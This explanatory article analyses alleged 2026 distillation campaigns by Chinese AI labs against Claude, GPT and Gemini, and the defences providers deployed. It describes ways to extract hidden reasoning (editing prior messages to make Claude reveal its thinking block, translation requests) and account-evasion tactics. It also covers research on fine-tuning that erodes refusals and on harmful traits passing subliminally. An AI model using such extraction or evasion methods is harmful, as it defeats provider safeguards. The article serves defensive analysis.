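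The provider also looks for patterns across requests. Anthropic's list includes repetition, heavy volume in a few areas, and subject matter that would suit a training set. In a campaign that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, every request contained the same instruction.

Providers can use account data to link requests that arrive separately. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than expected for their price. The agencies say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. One of those companies, StepFun, pooled its employees' accounts and spread sessions across them, according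 to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A single match is weak evidence, since colleagues in one office may share an internet address and a company card. The provider has to combine many matches until a group of accounts stands out. Distillers try to avoid these matches. Alibaba's accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from unrelated households.

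Even a well-supported link may lead only to a proxy service. The network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described in February mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, many of whom may have wanted to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, also says that using a proxy doesn't show that a customer is distilling.

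A provider needs evidence of who is behind the reseller before it can name a laboratory. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. Metadata from another campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. The timing of a third campaign matched the public product plans of MiniMax, another Chinese developer. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Any one of these clues could mislead, because people share and steal accounts, but several that point to the same laboratory would be hard to explain away.

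Anthropic says it tries to identify the organisation before acting, so that it can remove all of the organisation's accounts together. When it is confident, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts. When it sees only signs of reselling, or of use from an unsupported country, it can require account holders to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't. The check works against accounts opened under invented names, but less well against proxy services that use API keys (the codes that identify a paying account) stolen from real companies. It also can't stop customers from reselling access after they pass.

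### Why limits on single accounts fail

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Anthropic. Each account therefore averaged about

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{3{,}500} \approx 857$$

requests a day, or one every 100 seconds. A programmer's coding agent sends a new request at every step of a task and can get through hundreds in a working day. An account at this level would look busy, but not impossibly so.

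Suppose the provider caps each account at *L* requests a day. A distiller who wants *V* requests a day then needs

$$N = \frac{V}{L}$$

accounts. With a cap of 500, Alibaba would have needed 6,000 accounts instead of 3,500. With a cap of 100 it would have needed 30,000, which is not far beyond the largest network Anthropic has described, but many programmers would have run out of requests before lunch.

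Other campaigns put even less load on each account. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts in ten days, which is fewer than six per account per day. If the accounts took turns, the active ones carried more than that. Still, paying customers would not tolerate a cap low enough to catch traffic spread so thinly.

A cap on the whole network would be far more effective than limits on single accounts. If Anthropic had recognised the 3,500 accounts as a single customer and allowed that customer 10,000 requests a day, it would have blocked more than 99% of the peak traffic. But recognising the network is hard, and a provider that has done so can ban the accounts instead of capping them. Limits on single accounts still make distillation more expensive, because each extra account needs its own email address, payment method and plausible network connection.

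### The disclosures of February 2026

In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had detected new, disguised methods of getting round its defences. In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI says that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

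On the same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The prompts covered many kinds of task, and Google inferred that the aim was to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) reports that Google blamed "commercially motivated" actors, and calls the disclosure a self-assessment that casts Google as both victim and hero. Only Google has the data to show how much the attackers collected before it intervened.

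Anthropic's numbers, published on 23 February, were much larger. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and a response, to three companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for over 150,000, or about 1% of the total.

In some requests, DeepSeek asked for acceptable ways to answer politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. MiniMax was still collecting outputs when Anthropic found its campaign. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

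### Seven companies by September

In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). By September, Anthropic had attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese companies and published totals for five of them. The totals below are minimums, and the daily averages are calculated from them.

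| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba mainly wanted the reasoning of two Claude Opus models, and Anthropic says Alibaba used that reasoning to train three generations of its Qwen models. After Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the companies were apparently buying access from the same resellers.

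According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek collected some of their training data by silently passing some of their customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saving exchanges. DeepSeek selected customers who were using its models through coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

These customers had no reason to think that an American company would receive their data. One person, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, gave surveillance footage of an individual in Chengdu to what looked like Moonshot's Kimi model. DeepSeek relayed working credentials for a Russian government database. Xiaomi instead saved its customers' conversations with its own models and later replayed them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered one of its models free for a trial period partly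 to collect such conversations.

Relayed requests are harder to recognise than a distiller's own prompts because real customers ask about different things in different words. The provider therefore has to rely more on account and network data, which proxy services work hard to disguise. Relayed requests also save the distiller the expense of writing good prompts.

Some companies obtained Claude's answers to other people's prompts. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that had logged their users' conversations. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service, which sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect users' exchanges with those models.

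A company that buys transcripts sends the provider no requests, so the provider can't find it by studying traffic and has to find the reseller instead. SenseTime may have given itself away differently, by using Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Anthropic could presumably see evidence of the project in those conversations.

### Why the totals don't show a trend

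The 16 million exchanges of February and the 151 million that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba alone don't show that distillation grew about tenfold. The February total covers three other companies over an unstated period, so it can't be converted to a daily rate. SCSP also warns that Anthropic's counts are lower bounds that cover different periods.

DeepSeek and Moonshot appear in both sets of figures. DeepSeek's count rose about eightyfold and Moonshot's nearly sevenfold. Some of the increase may come from what Anthropic counted, because a company that sends its customers' requests through Claude will produce many more exchanges than one that writes its own prompts. Coding agents also split one task into a long series of exchanges, so the amount of training material in a million exchanges may vary widely depending on their source.

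Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba show how much such totals can depend on detection. The 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter took place between 22 April and 5 June, an average of 640,000 a day. The later total of 151 million covers May to July. If the June letter had counted every exchange up to 5 June, at least 122 million would have taken place in the remaining eight weeks, an average of about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily traffic after 5 June, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed, or both.

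A provider that gets better at linking accounts will report more distillation even if distillers' behaviour stays the same. Several companies also share proxy networks, which makes it harder to tell which company sent which traffic. Distillation of Claude may well have increased during 2026, but these figures can't show by how much.

### Testing the American advisory

The US government had been making accusations for months before the security agencies published theirs. In an April memo to federal agencies, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused mainly Chinese actors of distilling American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3 and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US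 says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026).

The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September is more specific. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists the American models each one distilled. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data from twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The table shows when ten of the twelve American models became available.

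| Model on the agencies' list | Released |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI product names, so their release dates are unclear. Eight of the twelve models came out after the original R1. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say this collection ended, so the list conflicts with the agencies' own dates.

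DeepSeek could have used most of the later models on the list for the updated versions of R1 and V3 that it released during 2025. But that wouldn't support the agencies' statement that DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The $5.6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's report on the original V3, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only models on the list that were definitely available at the time. SecureWorld also points out that the agencies don't offer a cost estimate. The list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 rivalled.

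The dates cast less doubt on the claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 about five weeks later, on 16 July. That was probably enough time to collect data and do some late training, but not to build a large model from scratch. Freifeld reports that Anthropic disabled Fable worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, so Moonshot had even less time than that.

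Anthropic's account doesn't clearly support the claim about Fable either. In September it said that only one of its distillation cases had involved models of the Fable or Mythos class. It described attempts on Fable by Zhipu, but named only Opus when describing Moonshot's campaign. The agencies may have had evidence from other sources, or Anthropic may have left some out.

The list of 18 models that Moonshot allegedly distilled contains smaller slips. "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" are two names for the same Google model. The list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI releases under a permissive licence, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed fraudulent accounts or OpenAI's permission to use it. These slips are a reason to give little weight to the claims about which model trained which, though they don't disprove that the campaigns took place.

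The advisory also provides less independent confirmation than it seems to. According to SecureWorld, the agencies cite companies' disclosures of networks with tens of thousands of accounts. They also repeat Anthropic's February account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Other parts are new, such as the accusations against StepFun, which isn't among the seven companies in Anthropic's September report. The agencies also say that distillers check output quality to detect countermeasures and automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one.

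The agencies say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed the companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* makes a stronger claim, describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by leaders in Beijing.

### Replies from China, and what outsiders can check

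None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Alibaba hadn't immediately responded to the accusation in June either.

The Chinese government gave the fullest reply in July, after the White House had accused Moonshot. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce says that the American accusations lack any evidence and amount to a double standard, because many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It doesn't name those companies. The translators, at Georgetown University, note that the ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models while also arguing that distillation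 is widespread in both countries.

The ministry also argues that Chinese companies release their models too soon after the American ones to have depended on distilling them. This is some evidence against the claim that K3 owed its abilities to Fable, but not against distillation in general, because a company can collect data from several generations of American models while it develops its own and add data from the newest one at the end.

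DeepSeek's most specific denial, made to *Nature*'s referees, is that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. This could be true even if DeepSeek used other outputs from OpenAI's models, such as the answers in its web data. It also doesn't necessarily conflict with the agencies' claim about the original R1, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't produce the hidden reasoning traces that o1 does. The denial doesn't cover the campaigns of 2026.

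Many people had little sympathy for Anthropic when it made its accusations in February. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement may affect whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, but not whether the accounts existed. Lichtenberg also notes that Anthropic hadn't announced any lawsuits against the three companies. In a lawsuit, the companies could have demanded to see the evidence and challenged it.

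The claim that Chinese laboratories used American models without permission on a large scale is fairly credible. OpenAI and Anthropic both accused DeepSeek, Anthropic describes several kinds of evidence that agree, and the ministry doesn't explain any of it. The exact totals are less certain, because outsiders can't see the logs, the account lists or the rules by which Anthropic assigned traffic to companies. As of October 2026, SCSP still described the counts as allegations that nobody had independently verified. There is even less public evidence about how much the data improved the student models, since a provider normally sees the requests but not the training that follows.

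Outsiders may be able to test the claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed off Claude's answers as their own. Claude models released since August 2026 watermark their text. If either company still relays requests to one of these models, its customers are receiving text with Anthropic's watermark, which an independent researcher with the key could detect without seeing any account records.

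## What happened when providers deployed defences

Showing customers a summary instead of the reasoning trace gives little protection if a distiller can still obtain the trace. Anthropic has summarised Claude's reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4, according to ai.rud.is, yet Anthropic says Alibaba collected the reasoning of two Opus models between May and July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added defences to keep the traces hidden, and both have reported large improvements. But they measured different things, and neither headline figure shows how much worse the distillers' models became.

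### Where reasoning can leak out

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a program prints the wrong dates. The model reasons about possible causes, then calls a tool (software outside the model) to run the program's tests. It writes the programmer a few sentences about the result, edits a file, runs the tests again, and repeats these steps until it can give a final answer. A distiller could learn from the private reasoning, the remarks between tool calls, or the instructions the model sends to the tools.

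Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all return summaries of their models' private reasoning. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also began shortening the remarks the model makes between tool calls. According to ai.rud.is, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces each remark of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase. A programmer might still read that the date parser was at fault, but not which other causes the model had ruled out. Paraphrasing did little to weaken student models in Jiang's experiments, but Jiang's paraphraser was supposed to keep the content. Haiku's shorter versions have to omit some of it, so they have a better chance of hindering distillation.

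For a few days after Fable 5 launched on 9 June, a bug limited this defence on one of the services that offered the model. Those days may have mattered because distillers move fast. MiniMax, for example, had earlier switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic disabled Fable worldwide after the US government restricted it on 12 June, so the bug may have lasted for much of the model's first period on sale.

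OpenAI uses classifiers to scan its models' instructions to tools for leaked reasoning before those instructions reach the customer, according to O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

### Tying reasoning to one conversation

When the programmer sends a second message, Claude needs its earlier reasoning to carry on from where it stopped. Anthropic therefore sends the reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, as a "thinking block". The customer's software can't read the block but sends it back with the rest of the conversation, and Claude works from the decrypted text.

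The weakness is that someone may be able to make Claude write out anything it can read. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could trick Claude into writing out the reasoning inside a thinking block by editing the messages before it. Anthropic describes such editing as a common and publicly documented technique for industrial-scale distillation.

Anthropic calls its remedy preserved thinking. The API now checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that produced it. If anything differs, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it remove the affected blocks and let Claude answer without them. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's API removes the reasoning automatically when a user or agent edits an earlier message. With either system, a distiller can no longer put old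 reasoning into a rewritten conversation and ask about it.

Anthropic introduced the check in stages. On Claude Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, it covers only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. On the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every account. Exempting older accounts left a gap on the earlier models, since some proxy services use keys stolen from established companies.

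Anthropic also restricts which models and accounts can use a block, to stop distillers from extracting the reasoning elsewhere. It limits the transfer of reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards, which might be easier to prompt into revealing it. On four of its newest models, only the account that created a block, or an account linked to it, can use the block. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move their collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban. It should also make bought transcripts, such as those SenseTime got from data vendors, less valuable, because the buyer gets the visible text but can't use its own account to extract the reasoning.

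Encryption had failed before these changes, when a vulnerability let Javaheri and colleagues read hidden traces from Claude and GPT models. Google had already fixed the vulnerability in Gemini, so it seems to have been ahead on this point. Further comparison is hard because Google's February disclosure includes no rate to compare with the other companies' figures.

### Blocking the attempts

A distiller can also try to persuade the model to repeat its reasoning without editing the conversation. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier against this. The classifier has caught several new kinds of attempt, including requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language. As of October it covered Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic puts the rate at which it wrongly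 stops honest customers below 0.1%, but this figure doesn't measure how many distillers it misses.

Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, an average account sent about 70 requests in two hours. If Anthropic had banned all 3,500 accounts after two hours, Alibaba would still have made about 250,000 requests. But to sustain its peak of nearly 3 million requests a day, it would have needed 3,500 new accounts every two hours, or about 42,000 a day. Fast bans could therefore make a large campaign very expensive without preventing a small one.

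OpenAI's evidence comes from a test of its own. On an internal benchmark of attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts, the success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, O’Shei reports. This is a huge improvement against the attacks in the benchmark. How much it would hinder a real distiller depends on how the remaining successes are distributed:

- If every technique works once in 500 tries, a distiller has to pay for about 500 requests to get one trace, and the failures would be easy to notice.
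- If one technique in 500 works every time, a distiller only has to find it.

The laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests was searching for a technique that worked. So the success rate of the best technique a distiller can find matters more than the average, and a fixed benchmark can't include techniques nobody has thought of yet.

### Anthropic's tests on student models

Fewer leaks are useful only if students trained on the remaining text turn out worse. Anthropic tested this directly for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers events up to 15 July, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Section 5.1.1 sets two conditions for a successful distillation attack, as ai.rud.is summarises it:

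- Volume: the distiller collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more.
- Uplift: the student really improves on tests of agentic abilities that Anthropic considers high-risk, which are coding, offensive cybersecurity and biology.

The volume condition is low compared with the campaigns Anthropic has described. One agent transcript may contain many exchanges. If the average were 100, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would make about 1.5 million transcripts, while Xiaomi's 400,000 would make only 4,000. A smaller collection can still be valuable, since DeepSeek began R1's supervised training with only thousands of sample traces. But the volume condition hardly matters for the largest campaigns, where the main question is whether the student improves.

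Anthropic measured how much base models (those not yet trained as assistants) improved when fine-tuned on transcripts from its commercial service. Its defences were to summarise private reasoning and shorten the remarks between tool calls. These defences clearly reduced the gains in agentic coding and cybersecurity, but results for biology were mixed.

Biology may differ because its tasks may depend mainly on facts, which a student can learn from the final answer. A coding agent succeeds by choosing a good sequence of steps, and a summary hides some of those choices. Similarly, Hartman and colleagues found that deleting sentences from reasoning traces hurt students on mathematics but not on a broad set of multiple-choice questions. This explanation of Anthropic's result is only a guess, and the biology tests may just have been noisier.

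According to ai.rud.is, the defences applied only to Fable 5 at the time of its coverage. This must mean the full combination of defences, because summaries of private reasoning had been standard since Opus 4. Alibaba's campaign targeted Opus models, so it mostly didn't have to deal with the shortened remarks. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" to deliberate bypass. The test covers only distillers who train on the text that the API normally returns, not those who extract the original reasoning.

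In October, Anthropic published a measure of how much that reasoning helps a student model. 许 reports that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. Hiding the full traces made a real difference, but how much of the benefit of distillation it removed depends on the student's score beforehand, which 许 doesn't give. If the student started at 60%, summaries preserved more than half of the gain. If it started at 70%, they preserved about a sixth.

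OpenAI found something similar on coding and defensive security tasks. According to O'Shei, students trained on exact traces did better than students trained on summaries, and still did after light RL. This fits the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, in which summaries still helped a student after RL only if another model had expanded them first. Neither O'Shei nor 许 describes a test with expanded summaries, so the companies' results don't show whether their summaries would withstand that attack.

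### What fell by 90 to 99 percent

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that, on "early evidence", its new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the number was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

The figure therefore doesn't measure a fall in requests, accounts, final answers or computer code. The defences would count as completely successful against a distiller who stopped extracting hidden reasoning but kept collecting everything else. The same is true of a distiller who rebuilt the reasoning from summaries, since that attack extracts no hidden tokens. The range is also wide, with distillers getting a tenth as much at the upper end as at the lower end.

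It is less clear what "before" means, because 許's account gives no dates for either side of the comparison.

Distillers had had little time to respond to the new defences when Anthropic published the October figure. Preserved thinking began on 31 August, so it had been running for at most six weeks, and Opus 5.5 had been on sale for about three. The campaigns in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) date from December 2025 to August 2026, so they ended around the time that preserved thinking started. Alibaba moved quickly to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first, and the October figure could change once distillers adapt to the new checks too.

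Anthropic can count only the extraction that it detects, which could bias the figure in either direction. Suppose that before the new defences distillers extracted 125 units of reasoning, of which Anthropic saw 100. Afterwards it sees 5, and reports a fall of 95%. The true fall depends on the part it can't see:

| Undetected extraction | Before | After | True fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
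| Falls as much as the detected part | 25 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Stays the same | 25 | 25 | 76% |
| Doubles, as distillers switch to methods that Anthropic misses | 25 | 50 | 56% |

There is good reason to expect some fall in the undetected part, because preserved thinking blocks the same technique on every account it covers, including those of distillers whom Anthropic has never noticed. But distillers had an obvious reason to move to older accounts, which were exempt on most models, or to forms of extraction that the classifier doesn't recognise. If detection has improved since the spring, the later count includes extraction that Anthropic would have missed earlier, so the reported figure understates the true fall.

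Anthropic benefits from announcing that its defences work, but it also made statements against its own interest. It told customers that the changes would inconvenience some of them, and said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. A large fall in the extraction that Anthropic can see is therefore believable, though the exact percentage is less reliable.

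### From fewer tokens to a weaker student

Even an accurate token count would be a poor guide to the quality of the student model. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them if each exchange in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. For comparison, the supervised training set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion.

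A 90% cut would leave those two companies with 15 to 40 billion tokens, about as many as Olmo 3's whole set or more. A 99% cut would leave only 1.5 to 4 billion, so going from a 90% cut to a 99% cut could matter more to a distiller than going from no defence to a 90% cut. These figures are only illustrative, because Lambert's estimate covers whole exchanges while Anthropic's percentage covers only reasoning.

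Lambert also calls quantity a "pretty crude way to measure impact". Researchers have often found that outputs from a particular teacher unexpectedly make a student worse, so a developer has to work out which data helps and how to mix it with the rest. A distiller with less data might lose little if it chose that data more carefully, or a great deal if it depended on rare examples of a difficult skill.

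Anthropic's coding test suggests a rough limit on how much a student model would lose without access to hidden reasoning. A student trained only on summaries scored 71.8%, compared with 80.4% for one trained on full traces. A similar student would therefore lose about 9 points if distillers could no longer extract any hidden reasoning but could collect as many summaries as before. Bans and shortened remarks between tool calls might lower the score further, while expanding the summaries might raise it.

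The defences also reduce only what distillers collect from now on. Alibaba can keep training on whatever reasoning it saved from the 151 million exchanges of May to July, though that data will become less useful as newer models overtake the ones that produced it. Anthropic urged other developers and platforms to adopt similar defences, 许 reports, because attackers will otherwise turn to less protected models. Its August report had already named a more drastic alternative, stealing a model's weights, which becomes more attractive as providers close the routes through the API. Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not designed to stop the most capable state hackers.

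## Whether the defences slow the spread of dangerous capabilities

Distillers could collect 99% fewer reasoning tokens without anyone being safer for it. The defences keep dangerous abilities behind safeguards only if all of these are true:

1. The student becomes substantially more capable than its developer could have made it without the teacher.
2. The gain extends to dangerous subjects, chiefly hacking and biological weapons.
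3. The student lacks safeguards that the teacher has.
4. Somebody releases the student openly, or uses it to do harm.
5. The defence delays this for long enough that somebody can make use of the time.

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which states several of its findings without giving figures.

### How much the student gains

Anthropic says that distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns against Claude collected. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, calls the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed".

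Both may be right. Anthropic's tests for its August Risk Report used base models, which have a lot of room to improve. A large Chinese laboratory adds Claude's outputs to a training process that already works, so it probably gains less. The effect on safety depends on how capable the student would have been without distillation, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that a developer can make a model much more capable with RL alone. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, distilling before RL helped a small Llama model much more than it helped the Qwen models.

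Javaheri and colleagues also describe how DeepSeek trained R1 in three cycles. In each cycle the company trained the model on example answers and then ran RL, and the improved model wrote better examples for the next cycle. A distiller could replace some of those examples with a stronger teacher's outputs. This probably helps most in the first cycle, before the distiller's own model can write good examples. RL uses more computing power than any other part of this later training, so a distiller can't simply make up for a shortage of chips with more text.

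Distillers also gain in ways other than imitation. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its infrastructure for developing models, to create RL environments and to research model architectures. Zhipu had Claude write training tasks, with solutions and tests. In these cases the distiller wants code that runs or a test that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones, and a provider could hide every reasoning trace and still supply it.

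When someone asks Anthropic's Fable for help with training frontier language models, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's reason, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, is that such help might speed up other developers who are building similarly risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe this risk is.

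### From general reasoning to hacking and biology

Distilling a model to improve its programming may also make it better at hacking. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. It says this is because general reasoning ability drives performance on nearly every task. This is easy to believe for hacking, because finding and fixing a bug takes much the same skills as finding and exploiting one.

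If the finding holds, a provider can't stop a dangerous ability from being copied just by refusing questions about it. But "can help" leaves open how much general data helps, and it probably doesn't supply everything. In June 2026 Zhipu put hundreds of thousands of exchanges through a pipeline for Claude's reasoning traces. It later built hacking exercises and collected answers to those too, which it probably wouldn't have done if general reasoning traces had given it all the hacking ability it wanted.

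The biology evidence is harder to interpret because hiding Claude's reasoning had mixed effects on students' biology scores in the tests that ai.rud.is describes. A higher score also doesn't establish that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic itself says that such tests provide "only ambiguous evidence of dangerous biological uses of AI".

A developer who lost access to a strong teacher would also have fewer alternatives in biology than in hacking. A program can check whether a model broke into a practice system, so a developer can train hacking with RL without a teacher. Most laboratory biology has no comparable automatic check. A working defence might therefore do more good in biology, but Anthropic's defences performed least reliably there.

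### Safeguards that were not copied, and safeguards nobody added

In September Anthropic said without qualification that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" when another laboratory distils it. Claude is protected partly by refusal training, which changes its weights, and partly by classifiers and account monitoring, which run outside the model. The classifiers and monitoring can't transfer, because a student model learns from Claude's text, which doesn't contain them.

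A distiller who asks for 100,000 solutions to programming problems will see very few refusals in the text and will probably discard them, because they don't help a model learn to program.

Training on harmless answers can even weaken refusals that a student already has. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took a Llama 2 chat model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests and trained it further on the Alpaca data, the everyday answers that the Stanford team had collected from OpenAI's model. Nobody had selected these answers to make a model less safe, but after training on them the model gave clearly harmful answers to 16% of a set of harmful requests, up from 0.3%.

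A careful teacher's habits might pass to the student in some subtler way. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found such an effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Harmful tendencies passed through filtered numbers in the same way.

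The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same underlying model, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and further training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. A small training step that makes the student match the teacher moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

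$$\Delta^\top (J^\top J \Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the two models start from different weights, Δ has no particular meaning for the student and the argument fails. Qwen and GLM don't start from Claude's weights. Subliminal learning is therefore no reason to expect that Claude's caution will reach them through mathematics or code, though it could matter when a provider distils its own models.

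A distiller can still copy caution deliberately. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek collected cautious answers to politically sensitive questions. It could have collected refusals to help with weapons in the same way. So when safeguards fail to transfer, this is partly because the distiller didn't try to copy them.

Testing a finished model can't show whether missing safeguards were lost in copying or never added. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published tests of DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models used as a reference. The difference is large, even allowing for possible bias in a government body's assessment of a foreign rival. But a developer that had never used anyone else's outputs could release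 an equally compliant model if it did little safety training.

Defences against distillation can delay a poorly guarded model or make it less capable, but they don't improve its safeguards, which weakens Anthropic's argument considerably. If a defence works and Alibaba needs six more months to reach the same ability by itself, Alibaba will still choose its model's safeguards, just as it would have with distillation.

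### Open release, secret use and ordinary misuse

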